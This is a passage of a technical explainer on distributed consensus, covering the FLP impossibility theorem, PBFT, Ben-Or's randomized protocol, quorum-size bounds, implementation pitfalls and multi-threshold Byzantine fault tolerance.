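An asynchronous network must eventually deliver every message, so it can't keep the outcome open by delivering nothing. As Roughgarden explains, the next step of the proof therefore has to work for any message in transit. Fischer and colleagues showed that from any bivalent configuration, the network can deliver any chosen message m, possibly after some others, and reach another bivalent configuration.

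Suppose this were false for some bivalent configuration and some message m addressed to Q. Then the configuration would become univalent whenever m arrived. Say it becomes no-valent if m arrives immediately. (If it becomes yes-valent, the same argument works with "yes" and "no" swapped.)

Since "yes" is still possible, some sequence of deliveries leads to it. Follow that sequence until just before m arrives, or to its end if m doesn't arrive in it. Delivering m at that point must make the configuration yes-valent. So m leads to "no" at the beginning of this path and to "yes" at the end of it. Somewhere along the path, a single delivery must make the difference. Call that message m′, and call the configuration just before it arrives D. From D:

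- if m arrives first, the configuration becomes no-valent;
- if m′ arrives and then m, it becomes yes-valent.

The whole decision now depends on which of two messages arrives first.

**The messages have different recipients.** Say m goes to Q and m′ goes to R. Neither recipient's response depends on whether the other has received its message, so delivering m and m′ in either order produces the same configuration. That configuration would have to be both no-valent and yes-valent, which is impossible.

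**Both messages go to Q.** Q knows which message came first and could act differently in the two cases. Suppose Q takes no steps after D. P and R can't tell whether it has crashed, so they must decide without it. Suppose they decide yes, and then Q, which was only slow, receives m. Nothing P and R did depended on Q, so the result is the same as if m had arrived at D and P and R had acted afterwards. That would make the configuration no-valent, which contradicts their yes decision. If they decide no instead, Q can receive m′ and then m, which would make the configuration yes-valent and contradict their no decision.

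Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains the same case with an actual crash. Q receives both messages and crashes before telling anyone which came first. The others have to decide without knowing the order, because only Q knew it.

### The endless run

The endless run starts from a bivalent configuration. The network delivers the oldest undelivered message, but first delivers however many newer messages are needed to keep the configuration bivalent. It then does the same with the message that is now the oldest, and repeats this forever. If ten messages are ahead of a particular message, it arrives after at most eleven repetitions. Every message therefore arrives, but no participant ever decides because the configuration stays bivalent.

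All the participants keep taking steps in this run, so none has crashed. But the protocol must still let P and R decide without Q, because Q could crash. The proof then shows that such a decision could be wrong if Q is only slow.

As with any breach of liveness, nobody could discover such a run just by watching the system. Robert Constable's *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever* (2011) points out that only a proof can show that the run continues forever. Constable gives a version of the FLP proof that can be used to construct the endless run. *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (Gafni and Losa, 2023) reports that researchers have also used a computer to check a related proof by Hagen Völzer.

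### Slow or crashed

The theorem depends on the fact that nobody can tell a crashed participant from a slow one. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* describe the moment when one server is about to receive a message that determines the outcome. If the server stops just after the message arrives, the others don't know which message it received, and they can't conclude that it has crashed even after ten million failed attempts to hear from it. If they decide without it, they may contradict a decision it has already made.

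In practice, systems use timeouts to guess which participants have crashed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) analyses what such guesses can achieve. In its scheme, every participant regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If participant Q's message is late, participant P adds Q to a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, P removes Q from the list and allows it more time in future. On many real networks, false suspicions eventually stop for long enough for the participants to reach a decision. In a fully asynchronous system, delays can keep growing beyond every new timeout, so the false suspicions may never stop.

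Chandra and Toueg designed consensus protocols in which wrong suspicions can prevent a decision but can't cause contradictory ones. A participant that everyone wrongly suspects must still reach the same decision as the others. They contrasted this with Isis, a system that forces a wrongly suspected participant to crash, so that the suspicion becomes true.

Gafni and Losa showed that consensus can be impossible even when participants never crash and work in synchronized rounds. In one of their models, the network may lose any or all of the messages from one participant in each round, and the affected participant can change from round to round. They proved that for groups of more than two participants, consensus is possible in this model only if it is possible in the FLP model, and then gave a short proof that it is impossible.

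With three participants, suppose the decision depends on Q: the group decides no if Q is silent from now on, and yes if all messages get through. Consider what happens if the network loses all of Q's messages in this round:

- If the group would still decide yes once all later messages get through, the decision still depends on Q, and the next round starts from the same situation.
- If the group would now decide no, compare three versions of the round, in which Q's messages reach nobody, only P, or both P and R. The decision is no in the first version and yes in the last, so it must change between two neighbouring versions. These differ only in whether one participant, say P, heard from Q. If P stays silent from then on, the others can't tell the two versions apart and make the same decision in both. In one of the two versions, the decision therefore depends on whether P is silent.

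The network can keep the decision dependent on some participant in this way in every round, so the participants never decide. But this requires that the network be able to block all of a participant's messages in a round. Gafni and Losa note that if at least one of the chosen participant's messages gets through in each round, an earlier protocol by Nicola Santoro and Peter Widmayer achieves consensus.

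### The window of vulnerability

Fischer and colleagues were writing for database designers. When a transaction affects several computers, either all of them must install its results or all must discard them. The existing protocols for this in asynchronous systems all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one slow or unreachable participant could keep everyone waiting indefinitely. The theorem implies that every such protocol has this window.

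Suppose P collects the votes on the payment, decides, and announces the result. Q and R have both voted yes, and then P goes silent. P may have recorded the payment in its ledger, or it may have voted no and discarded it. Q and R can't tell which, and either choice might contradict P, so they have to wait. The protocol with rounds doesn't depend on P in this way, but it has a different kind of window, because well-timed delays can keep the three exchanging votes forever.

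### Participants that are dead from the start

In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues also showed that participants can reach consensus in an asynchronous system if more than half of them are alive when the protocol begins and nobody dies while it is running. This holds even though the survivors don't know who is dead.

Their protocol has two stages. Let L be the smallest majority, which is two out of three or four out of seven.

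1. Each living participant announces itself to everyone and waits until it has heard from L − 1 others. It makes a list of their names.
2. It sends everyone its vote and its list. It then waits for the votes and lists of everyone on its own list, of everyone on those lists, and so on until no new names appear.

This wait always ends. Every participant named on a list has sent a message, so it was alive at the start. By assumption it stays alive, so its next message will arrive.

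The participants then look for a core group, whose members are all connected to each other through the lists and list nobody outside the group. Each list has L − 1 names, so a core group has at least L members. That is more than half of all the participants, so there can be only one core group. Everyone identifies the same group and applies the same rule to its votes.

Suppose P lists Q, Q lists P, and R lists P. The core group is P and Q, and all three participants use only those two votes, so R ignores its own. If instead P lists Q, Q lists R, and R lists P, all three votes count.

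The majority is necessary because otherwise two halves of a group could each assume the other was dead and decide separately. The assumption that nobody dies later is also necessary, because if a participant announced itself and then crashed, the others might wait forever for its second message.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The FLP theorem shows that every deterministic protocol that tolerates a crash and preserves agreement and validity has at least one endless run in an asynchronous system. It doesn't show that such a run is likely. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) notes that people routinely cite the theorem as proof that "distributed consensus is impossible", which is a much broader claim.

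In the example with three participants, suppose that at every step each participant is equally likely to hear first from either of the other two, independently of everything else. With two votes for yes and one for no, the outcome stays open only if exactly one of the two yes-voters proposes yes and exactly one of the other two participants then hears that proposal first. Each of these has a probability of 1/2, so the probability that the outcome is still open is 1/4 after one round and about one in a million after ten.

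These odds don't protect against an attacker who can control the delays. In *Obfuscated Consensus*, Aspnes, Dolev and Hendin (2025) studied how much work it takes to find a bad sequence of steps. Their participants communicate through shared memory and must each decide within s steps, so a bad sequence makes them disagree instead of continuing forever. If a participant's computation takes at most time t in total, an attacker who knows the programs can find such a sequence in time proportional to s × t, without searching through every possible order. They also designed a protocol that makes the attacker do about this much work, under an idealized assumption about cryptographic hash functions.

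The theorem still allows a protocol to guarantee safety. The protocol for P, Q and R keeps its copies of the ledger consistent however long messages take, and so does Paxos, a widely used consensus protocol described in James Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), but neither guarantees a decision. Designers can also choose to give up safety instead. Roughgarden points out that when a network is under attack, blockchain protocols in which participants follow the longest chain of blocks continue to process transactions but may let the copies of the ledger diverge, while others, such as Tendermint, keep all copies the same but may stop processing transactions.

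The theorem covers only protocols that use neither randomness nor timing. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* explain that Google can work because the theorem's assumptions are stricter than they look. Real servers have clocks and can generate random numbers. A randomized protocol still has runs that never end, but their probability can be zero. A protocol that relies on timeouts can guarantee a decision if delays eventually stay within a limit. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results do not show that such problems "cannot be 'solved' in practice", and called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for weaker requirements, such as a decision with probability 1.

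## Protocols that never contradict themselves and resume when messages arrive

Researchers soon found ways around the FLP theorem. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, let participants flip coins and guaranteed a decision only with probability 1. In 1984 Dwork and colleagues presented the first version of their work on partial synchrony. Their protocols guarantee a decision only if the network eventually delivers messages on time. Both approaches weaken the termination requirement and leave agreement and validity intact.

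### A decision once the network settles

Under partial synchrony, the participants don't have to decide until after the global stabilization time, when every message starts to arrive within a limit Δ. They don't know when that time comes. If they did, they could wait for it and then run a protocol for synchronous networks (Roughgarden, 2021, *Foundations of Blockchains Lectures #6*).

The limit has to hold only until the participants have decided. With signed messages, the protocol by Dwork and colleagues takes at most 4(n + 1) rounds after the network settles, or 32 for seven participants. If nobody knows Δ, the participants can make each round slightly longer than the last, so that eventually every message arrives in time.

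However, outages do have to end. If an outage permanently splits a group in two, each half must either stop answering some requests or risk contradicting the other, even if no participant is faulty. This is the CAP principle, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Roughgarden suggests that a bank might stop answering, while a search engine might keep going because showing two users slightly different results does little harm.

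The protocols by Dwork and colleagues use locks to preserve agreement. The participants take turns as leader. A leader may propose a value only if at least n − f participants have said they can accept it. Participants who receive the proposal lock the value, and then accept a different value only if they see proof of an equally recent or newer lock on that value. The leader decides once 2f + 1 participants have confirmed their locks. At least f + 1 of these are honest and will keep their locks, so at most n − f − 1 participants could accept a different value, one fewer than a later leader would need to propose it.

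According to the Dijkstra Prize citation from DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, this work gave practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems".

### How large a quorum has to be

Most later protocols rely on a similar count of votes. A question is settled when a quorum of q participants cast matching votes. Two quorums contain 2q votes between them, but there are only n participants, so at least 2q − n participants must have voted in both.

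For safety, this overlap must include an honest participant. If everyone in it were faulty, they could equivocate by approving a payment in one quorum and rejecting it in the other, and both decisions would stand. The overlap must therefore be larger than f:

$$2q - n > f.$$

For liveness, the honest participants must be able to form a quorum by themselves, because the f faulty ones may never vote:

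$$q \le n - f.$$

Even the largest quorum that liveness allows, q = n − f, satisfies the first condition only if 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f.

| Participants (n) | Faulty (f) | Quorum (q) | Smallest overlap | Safe if the faulty equivocate? | Live if the faulty stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Yes | No |
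| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Yes | No |

Only a quorum of five works with seven participants, and no quorum works with six. The table covers the case where the same two participants might either lie or stay silent. A designer who expects more of one fault than the other can choose a different quorum.

If participants can crash but never lie, nobody votes both ways, so an overlap of one participant is enough and the requirement falls to n > 2f.

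### Why signatures don't help here

This derivation covers only protocols that decide by quorum. Dwork and colleagues proved that on a partially synchronous network every protocol needs n > 3f to tolerate Byzantine faults, even if participants sign their messages.

Suppose six participants, grouped into pairs A, B and C, use a protocol meant to tolerate two faulty participants. Both members of A want to approve a payment, both members of C want to reject it, and both members of B are faulty. The network delays all messages between A and C. The members of B act toward A as if they wanted to approve and had heard nothing from C, and toward C as if they wanted to reject and had heard nothing from A.

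To A, this looks exactly like a run in which C has crashed and everyone else wants to approve. Only two participants are faulty in such a run, so the protocol has to reach a decision, and validity requires that decision to be "approve". So A approves, and by the same reasoning C rejects. The network can hold back the messages between A and C until both pairs have decided, and deliver messages promptly from then on. Agreement therefore fails even though the network stayed within the rules.

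B didn't need to forge any messages, because it signed only its own. In the ring argument for synchronous networks, the traitor had to imitate honest participants, which signatures prevent. Here B relies instead on the network delaying messages between A and C. Roughgarden describes each faulty participant as knocking out two honest ones: the network delays the messages of one, and the faulty participant's conflicting messages cancel out the other's.

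### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) turned these ideas into PBFT, a protocol fast enough for ordinary use. PBFT uses time limits only for liveness. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, relied on them for safety, so an attacker could delay honest participants until the others took them for faulty and expelled them, which could leave the faulty ones with too much power.

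Suppose four participants, numbered 0 to 3, each keep a copy of a payment ledger, and one of them may be faulty. Then n = 4, f = 1 and the quorum is 3. All honest participants must record the same payments in the same order. If an account has $100 and two payments of $80 are waiting, the order determines which one goes through.

The protocol divides time into numbered views, each with one leader. Participant 0 leads view 0, participant 1 leads view 1, and so on. After participant 3, participant 0 leads again. A client sends the leader a payment request, and three steps follow.

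**Pre-prepare.** The leader assigns the payment a place in the order, say number 12, and sends this number to the others in a signed message. An honest participant accepts only one payment for number 12 in each view. This rule protects safety but isn't enough by itself, because a faulty leader can equivocate by offering payment X to participant 1 and payment Y to participant 2.

In the prepare phase, each participant that accepts the leader's message tells all the others which payment it accepted. A participant counts as prepared when it has the leader's message and matching messages from two participants besides the leader, possibly including itself. Three participants then support the same payment for number 12. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, and at least one of these is honest. So one honest participant can't be prepared for X while another is prepared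 for Y in the same view.

In the **commit** step, each prepared participant tells the others that it is prepared. Once a participant has three such announcements, including its own, it records the payment. This step protects agreement if the leader changes. At least two of the three announcements come from honest participants, who can prove that they prepared this payment. The next leader must hear from three of the four participants, so it will hear from at least one of these two.

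Without the commit step, a change of leader could cause a contradiction. Suppose participant 3 prepares payment X, records it immediately and then loses its connection. Participants 1 and 2 haven't received enough messages to prepare X, and participant 0 is faulty and hides what it knows. When these three move to a new view, none of them reports X, and the new leader can give number 12 to payment Y. Participant 3 then has X in its ledger where the others have Y.

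The client accepts a result when two participants report it, since at least one of them must be honest. If participant 3 never answers, the other three can still complete every step, so its silence doesn't stop the payments.

In a standard benchmark, a file server built on PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary server with no copies. Castro and Liskov had proved the complete protocol correct, but the code they tested could not yet replace a failed leader.

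### Replacing a silent leader

If participant 0 goes silent while it is leader, the client gets no answer and sends its request to everyone. Participants 1, 2 and 3 pass the request on to the leader and start their timers. When a participant's timer runs out, it stops taking part in view 0 and asks to move to view 1. Its message includes proof of every payment it has prepared since the group last agreed on the state of the ledger.

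Participant 1, the new leader, needs three of these messages, including its own. For each number in the order, it must again propose the payment with the most recent proof, under the same number. If nobody has proof of a payment for a number, the leader proposes an empty request instead. It sends the three messages along with its proposals, so the others can check that it hasn't dropped or replaced anything. The participants then repeat the prepare and commit steps, but nobody records the same payment twice.

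The timer protects liveness and the proofs protect safety. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) gives the general rule that the group that commits a payment and the group that changes the view must share at least one correct member. Without that overlap, the system can lose safety, and it loses liveness if too few participants respond to form either group.

Suppose that participant 0 was honest but slow. The timers gave a false alarm, but the participants follow the same steps. If any honest participant has already recorded a payment, at least one of the three messages to the new leader contains proof of it, and the payment keeps its number. Participants who have left view 0 ignore late messages from it. The group has lost time and sent extra messages, but no two ledgers conflict.

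A group that changed leaders too readily might never finish a payment, however. PBFT therefore has several safeguards for liveness:

- A participant doubles its timeout after each failed view. If agreement takes 30 seconds and the first timeout is one second, the first five views fail after a total of 31 seconds, and the sixth lasts 32 seconds, which is long enough.
- A participant doesn't start the timer for a new view until three participants have asked for that view. This keeps the faster ones from running ahead.
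- If two others ask for a later view, a participant joins them even if its own timer is still running. At least one of the two is honest, so this can't be only a faulty participant's attempt to cause trouble.
- The leadership rotates, so at most f faulty leaders can follow one another.

These safeguards work unless delays keep growing faster than the timeouts. Then the participants keep changing leaders and never decide, as the FLP theorem allows, but they still don't contradict each other.

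### Deciding with coin flips

Ben-Or's protocol uses no timeouts. Its version for crashes, which needs n > 2f, extends the two-step voting rounds of P, Q and R from the discussion of the FLP theorem to any number of participants. At each step, a participant waits for n − f messages, including its own. It proposes a value if more than n/2 participants voted for it, and decides a value if more than f proposed it. If it receives at least one proposal, it votes for the proposed value in the next round. If it receives none, it flips a coin to choose its next vote instead of defaulting to "no". Decentralized Thoughts (2022) gives a short version for n = 2f + 1, in which everyone waits for f + 1 messages at each step.

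P, Q and R never decided because P and Q voted "yes" in every round, while R received no proposals and defaulted to "no". If R flips a coin instead of defaulting, it switches to "yes" half the time. When it does, all three vote "yes" and decide in the next round. The same order of messages can keep them undecided for ten rounds only if R's coin comes up "no" ten times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

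The network might do better by watching the coins and choosing a new order after each flip. Ben-Or stated that the protocol terminates with probability 1 even against an opponent who sees everything, but his short paper didn't include a proof. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, gave what they believed was the first full one. They considered the rounds in pairs. Whatever the network does during a pair, some lucky combination of at most 2n flips gives everyone the same vote by the end, and they decide in the next round. The probability of this is at least

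$$2^{-2n}.$$

For three participants, that is 1/64 per pair of rounds. The probability that they are still split after 1,000 rounds is therefore at most (63/64)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.04%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

This is consistent with the FLP theorem. In the theorem's endless run, each participant's response to each message is predictable, so messages can always be delivered in a way that keeps both outcomes possible. The result of a coin flip can't be predicted. An endless run still exists, because R's coin could come up "no" forever, but its probability is zero. Agreement and validity don't depend on the coins.

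Correia, Veronese and colleagues (2010), in *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems*, found that nearly all randomized protocols make termination probabilistic in this way. The two exceptions they knew of always terminate but have some probability of breaking agreement.

Ben-Or warned that his protocol can be slow, because the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the size of the group. The number stays constant if f grows no faster than the square root of n. Later protocols often use a shared coin, which shows every participant the same result. Correia and colleagues explain that this takes far fewer rounds but can need cryptography that requires a lot of computation. However, Aguilera and Toueg proved that if a shared coin replaces the separate coins in Ben-Or's protocol, and f is at least a third of n, an opponent who sees everything can prevent a decision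 forever with probability at least 1/2.

Ben-Or also gave a version for Byzantine faults. Participants propose or decide a value only if more than (n + f)/2 of them support it, which is the condition 2q − n > f rearranged. This version requires n > 5f, so a group needs at least eleven members to tolerate two faulty ones. Ben-Or didn't know whether fewer would do, but Gabriel Bracha showed in 1984 that n > 3f is enough.

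### Fewer messages and fewer steps

In PBFT's prepare and commit steps, participants send their votes to everyone else. With 100 participants, this takes almost 20,000 messages for each decision. In HotStuff, a later protocol by Yin and colleagues, participants send their votes only to the leader. The leader combines a quorum of votes into a quorum certificate, which proves to everyone that enough participants voted. One round of voting then takes about 200 messages. As *Sharpedo* (2026) explains, HotStuff also replaces a leader who fails to produce a certificate in time. If delays stay longer than the timeout, participants keep changing leaders without reaching a decision, just as in PBFT.

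HotStuff can also start work on a new decision before finishing the previous one, so one round of voting advances several decisions at once. *Beyond the Whitepaper* (Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin, 2024) notes that protocols that do this often need several successful views in a row before they can commit anything, so consecutive bad leaders do more damage.

*Fast Tendermint* (2026) removes a step from Tendermint, a protocol that many blockchains use, so that participants can decide after a proposal and a single round of votes when all goes well. In exchange, the modified protocol requires n > 5f.

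A larger group can make up for the missing round. Suppose that there are six participants, one of them faulty, and that five vote for payment X, which someone records immediately. A new leader then hears from five of the six. At least four of those voted for X, and at most one of the four lies about it. So at least three report X and at most two report anything else, and the new leader can safely follow the majority. With five participants and a quorum of four, the reports could be tied at two against two. To tolerate two faulty participants, *Fast Tendermint* needs eleven participants instead of seven. Its designers have not yet fully implemented it or tested its speed.

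Blockchains have a strong incentive to reach agreement quickly, because they have to do it again and again. Solana activated a new consensus protocol, Alpenglow, on October 21, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Solana's Alpenglow Upgrade Targets 150-Millisecond Finality* (2026), it is meant to make transactions irreversible in about 150 milliseconds instead of 12.8 seconds.

### How implementations lose the guarantees

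Proving a protocol correct doesn't help if the program departs from it. Wong and colleagues, who have built and audited consensus software, found that most of the programs they worked with differed considerably from the published protocols.

A protocol can also contradict itself if its quorums are too small. Suppose there are n = 105 participants, of whom at most f = 34 may be faulty. Many papers give the quorum as 2f + 1, which is 69 here. But two quorums of 69 may share only 33 participants, and all 33 could be faulty. The formula is safe only if n is exactly 3f + 1. The correct choice here is n − f = 71, because two quorums of 71 share at least 37 participants, including at least three honest ones.

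Participants also have to vote on exactly the same thing. One cryptocurrency application that Wong and colleagues examined encoded its blocks ambiguously, so participants could lie about the contents of a block under vote. Their example is a transfer of 100 tokens from Alice to Bob with a fee of 15. If a program joins these fields without separators, it gets "AliceBob10015". A transfer of 1,001 tokens with a fee of 5 produces the same text and therefore the same digital fingerprint, so a vote for the first transfer would also count as a vote for the second.

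An honest participant can equivocate if it crashes after sending a proposal but before saving a record of it. It may restart without a record of the proposal and send a different one. To prevent this, it has to save the record before sending the proposal.

Some systems save space by combining many signatures into one. If such a system doesn't check that participants know the secret keys behind their public keys, two colluding participants may be able to forge a quorum certificate that includes votes the other members never cast. The vote count is then not evidence that a quorum voted.

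Other mistakes break liveness. In one program, participants recorded a message as received before checking its signature. An attacker could send a message in another participant's name, with an invalid signature and a view number far in the future. The recipients would reject the message but remember the view number, then discard that participant's real messages as duplicates until the group reached that view. By impersonating enough participants this way, the attacker could prevent the group from forming a quorum and halt the network.

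Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical description of the protocol, catches only some of these errors. Wong and colleagues report that it usually covers safety alone, because liveness is harder to define and check. They also report that programmers often change the code without updating the description. Testing can help find errors in the code itself. A method called Twins runs two copies of a participant under the same identity, so they contradict each other without anyone programming an attack. Its developers ran 44 million scenarios a day and found both known and new attacks on safety.

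If every participant runs the same software, a single flaw can make all of them faulty at once, whatever value of f the designers chose. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend that each participant have its own implementation, operating system, administrator and root password. Wong and colleagues advise that no more than a third of participants run the same implementation, and that participants not all depend on the same cloud provider.

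## Giving up tolerance of silence to gain tolerance of lies

The protocols described so far use a single number, f, to limit both lying and silent members. A group built for f = 2 stays consistent if two members lie and keeps deciding if two members go silent. The two limits can differ. Let $f_s$ be the largest number of faulty members the group can have and stay safe, and $f_l$ the largest number it can have and stay live.

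The overlap rule for quorums links the two. It now reads 2q − n > $f_s$, and the largest quorum that can decide without $f_l$ members is q = n − $f_l$. Substituting this value of q gives

$$n > 2f_l + f_s.$$

If both limits equal f, this is the familiar n > 3f. A group of seven has four options:

| Quorum (q) | Smallest overlap | Silent members tolerated ($f_l$) | Liars tolerated ($f_s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
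| 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each extra silent member costs the group two liars, because a smaller quorum takes one member away from each of the two overlapping sets. With a quorum of six, three faulty members can block every payment but can't make honest members record conflicting ones. With a quorum of four, the group survives three crashes, but a single liar can split it. (A lone agent makes only one count of the approvals, so a different rule applies to it.)

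In *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus*, Lamport (2002) stated this bound for protocols in general, apart from a few special cases. Earlier work had considered only groups with no liars and groups with equal limits. Lamport suggested a low $f_s$ where malicious failures are rare and a high one where safety matters more than liveness. He also stated that a group generally needs n > 2Q + $f_l$ + 2$f_s$ to decide within two message delays despite Q failures. If Q, $f_l$ and $f_s$ all equal f, this becomes n > 5f, the size that Fast Tendermint requires.

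The argument with the pairs A, B and C shows why protocols without quorums can't do better. Suppose a group of seven tries to tolerate two silent members and three liars. Put two honest members in A, two in C and the three liars in B, and let the network delay all messages between A and C. Two silent members must not stop the group, so A and C each have to decide without the other, and the liars can make their decisions differ. The number of silent members counts twice in the bound because each side must be able to decide without the other.

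### Which fault to expect

In *UpRight Cluster Services*, Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009) expected machines to crash more often than they send wrong messages. Their software library, UpRight, has one setting for the total number of failures a service can survive and another for how many of those can involve wrong messages. A service needs five machines to survive two crashes. With a sixth, it also survives if one of the two failed machines sends wrong messages. In a test with mostly read requests, the protection slowed the coordination service Zookeeper from 15,645 to 10,823 operations per second.

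Clement and colleagues doubted that tolerating many liars would help much, because many simultaneous liars probably share a cause, such as a bug that gives an intruder control of every machine. Kouznetsov, Bhattacharjee and Rodrigues also worried about bugs and attacks but drew the opposite conclusion in *Large-Scale Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2007). They suggested that a system usually has very few faults but occasionally has a great many, and that it should at least remain consistent then. Ten servers with a quorum of nine are safe with up to seven liars, but two silent servers can stop them.

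Kouznetsov and colleagues proposed handling stalls by giving each group of servers a backup group. As long as the number of lying servers stays within the limit, the first group can stop but can't contradict itself, so the backup can treat it like a single machine that has crashed. This was work in progress, and on their closing slide they still asked whether it would work.

### Liars who want the group to keep going

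Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019), in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, pointed out that an attacker can profit from spending the same money twice, but usually gains nothing from halting the network and may lose fees. They therefore defined an "alive-but-corrupt" participant, which does whatever it can to break safety but helps the group reach decisions if it can't.

A group of seven with a quorum of six is safe with four ordinary Byzantine members, but it may stall. If three of the four are alive-but-corrupt and only one is fully Byzantine, the group is also live, because the three will vote once they find that they can't cause a contradiction.

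Malkhi and colleagues also let each client choose how many votes to wait for. The participants run the protocol with a fixed quorum $q_r$, and a client treats a payment as final when $q_c$ of them have voted for it in both rounds of voting. A conflicting payment would need $q_r$ votes, so the client is safe if the total number of faulty participants is less than $q_c + q_r - n$. It eventually gets its answer if at most $n - q_c$ are fully Byzantine. For seven participants with $q_r$ = 5, the limits are:

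| Votes the client waits for | Fully Byzantine participants tolerated | All faulty participants tolerated | The same, if the whole group raises its quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A client that raises only its own threshold gains half as much tolerance of lies as a group that raises everyone's, because only one of the two overlapping sets grows, but it doesn't slow down anyone else. The same client might wait for five votes on a $5 payment and for all seven on a $1 million payment, because more participants might conspire to steal the larger amount.

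A client can also choose a limit Δ, assume that messages arrive within it, and accept a payment once $q_r$ participants report that a period of 2Δ has passed without a conflicting proposal or a change of leader. An honest participant's proposal reaches the others within Δ, and if any of them had already voted for something else, that vote would come back within another Δ. With $q_r$ = 5, the client is safe against four faulty participants. A client that sets Δ too low may accept a payment that the group later reverses, but other clients are unaffected because the participants themselves never use Δ.

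The assumption about motives is the weak point, because an extortionist who threatens to halt a payment network gains from a stall. To prove liveness, Malkhi and colleagues also had to assume that every client has chosen a suitable threshold. If one careless client is open to theft, their definition doesn't specify whether alive-but-corrupt participants will keep helping the others. They expected that rational attackers would, but left the analysis for later.

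In later protocols, waiting longer makes a decision safer. *Orcaella* (2026) lets a client tolerate additional equivocators if it waits two more message delays. If those equivocators attack, the group may stop until it recovers, but decisions made after the longer wait stay safe. In *Strengthened Fault Tolerance in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Replication* (2021), a decision becomes harder to overturn as time passes if messages arrive on time and few participants are faulty.

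### Not knowing whether the network is punctual

Blum, Katz and Loss (2019), in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, divided f by the state of the network. They wanted a protocol that withstands $t_{sync}$ Byzantine members if every message arrives within a known limit, and $t_{async}$ if messages can take arbitrarily long. The members don't know which kind of network they are on. For $t_{async}$ below n/3 and $t_{sync}$ between n/3 and n/2, they proved that such a protocol exists exactly when

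$$t_{async} + 2t_{sync} < n.$$

A group of ten can therefore tolerate three faulty members on either a punctual or a slow network. Alternatively, it can tolerate four on a punctual network but only one on a slow network.

The protocol has two stages. In the first, members broadcast signed votes, wait for the time limit, and adopt the majority value if enough votes arrive. Otherwise they keep their own vote. They then use the result as their input to the second stage, an asynchronous protocol with a shared coin. If messages arrive on time, the honest members all enter the second stage with the same value, and the second stage preserves it. If messages are late, they may enter it with different values, and the second stage brings them to agreement. If the honest members all started with the same vote, the first stage can't change it, even when messages are late.

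Besides the coin, the protocol needs unforgeable signatures and a list of public keys that everyone holds in advance. On the punctual network, all members must also start at the same time and have clocks that run at the same rate.

The proof that no protocol can do better again uses two honest groups with liars between them. On a punctual network, $t_{sync}$ silent members must be faulty, so the rest have to decide without them. On a slow network, the same number of silent members may be honest, with their messages delayed. The other members can't tell the two cases apart, so they have to decide in both, and on the slow network $t_{async}$ liars can then make the two honest groups reach different decisions.

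Momose and Ren (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, separated both the kinds of damage and the kinds of network. They write β for the number of faults that safety survives and γ for the number that liveness survives, with a subscript s for a synchronous network and a for a partially synchronous one. Their bound is

$$\beta_a + 2\gamma_s < n.$$

Since the members don't know how the network is behaving, they always use the same quorum, n − $\gamma_s$. The liars in the bound are those tolerated when messages may be late. When messages are on time, honest members can catch equivocation by waiting to hear whether anyone else received a conflicting proposal, so they can stay safe with many more liars. If outsiders must be able to verify a decision from the votes alone, every quorum needs an honest member, which requires $\beta_s + \gamma_s$ < n. Seven members with a quorum of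 five can then tolerate two liars when messages are late and four when they are on time, and two silent members in either case. The extra wait makes each decision take more than twice the assumed limit on delay.

Safety has parts of its own. Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus*, set separate limits for agreement ($t_c$), validity ($t_v$) and termination ($t_t$). For consensus with a small probability of failure, they found two conditions to be necessary and sufficient:

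$$\max(t_c, t_v) + 2t_t < n \quad\text{and}\quad 2t_v + t_t < n.$$

In a group of seven where one member may be silent, a quorum of six preserves agreement with up to four liars, meaning they can't cause contradictory decisions. Validity, which requires the group to decide what its honest members want when they all want the same thing, can survive only two. Suppose three honest members want to approve a payment, three liars behave like honest members who want to reject it, and the seventh is silent. Nobody can tell which three are honest, so the group can't be sure of making the decision the honest members want.

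### One record that keeps growing and one that stays final

In *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols*, Neu, Tas and Tse (2020) instead used two ledgers for blockchains whose participants can go offline, or "sleep", whenever they like. If half the participants fall silent, the rest can't tell whether they are asleep or on the far side of a broken network. The rest should carry on if the others are asleep, but if the network is broken, both sides may carry on and write conflicting histories. No single ledger can handle both situations well.

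An ebb-and-flow protocol therefore keeps an available ledger and a finalized ledger, which is always an opening part of the available one.

- The finalized ledger never contradicts itself as long as fewer than a third of all participants are faulty. It may stop growing, but it catches up after the network has settled and everyone is awake.
- The available ledger stays consistent and keeps growing as long as messages arrive on time and fewer than half of the awake participants are faulty.

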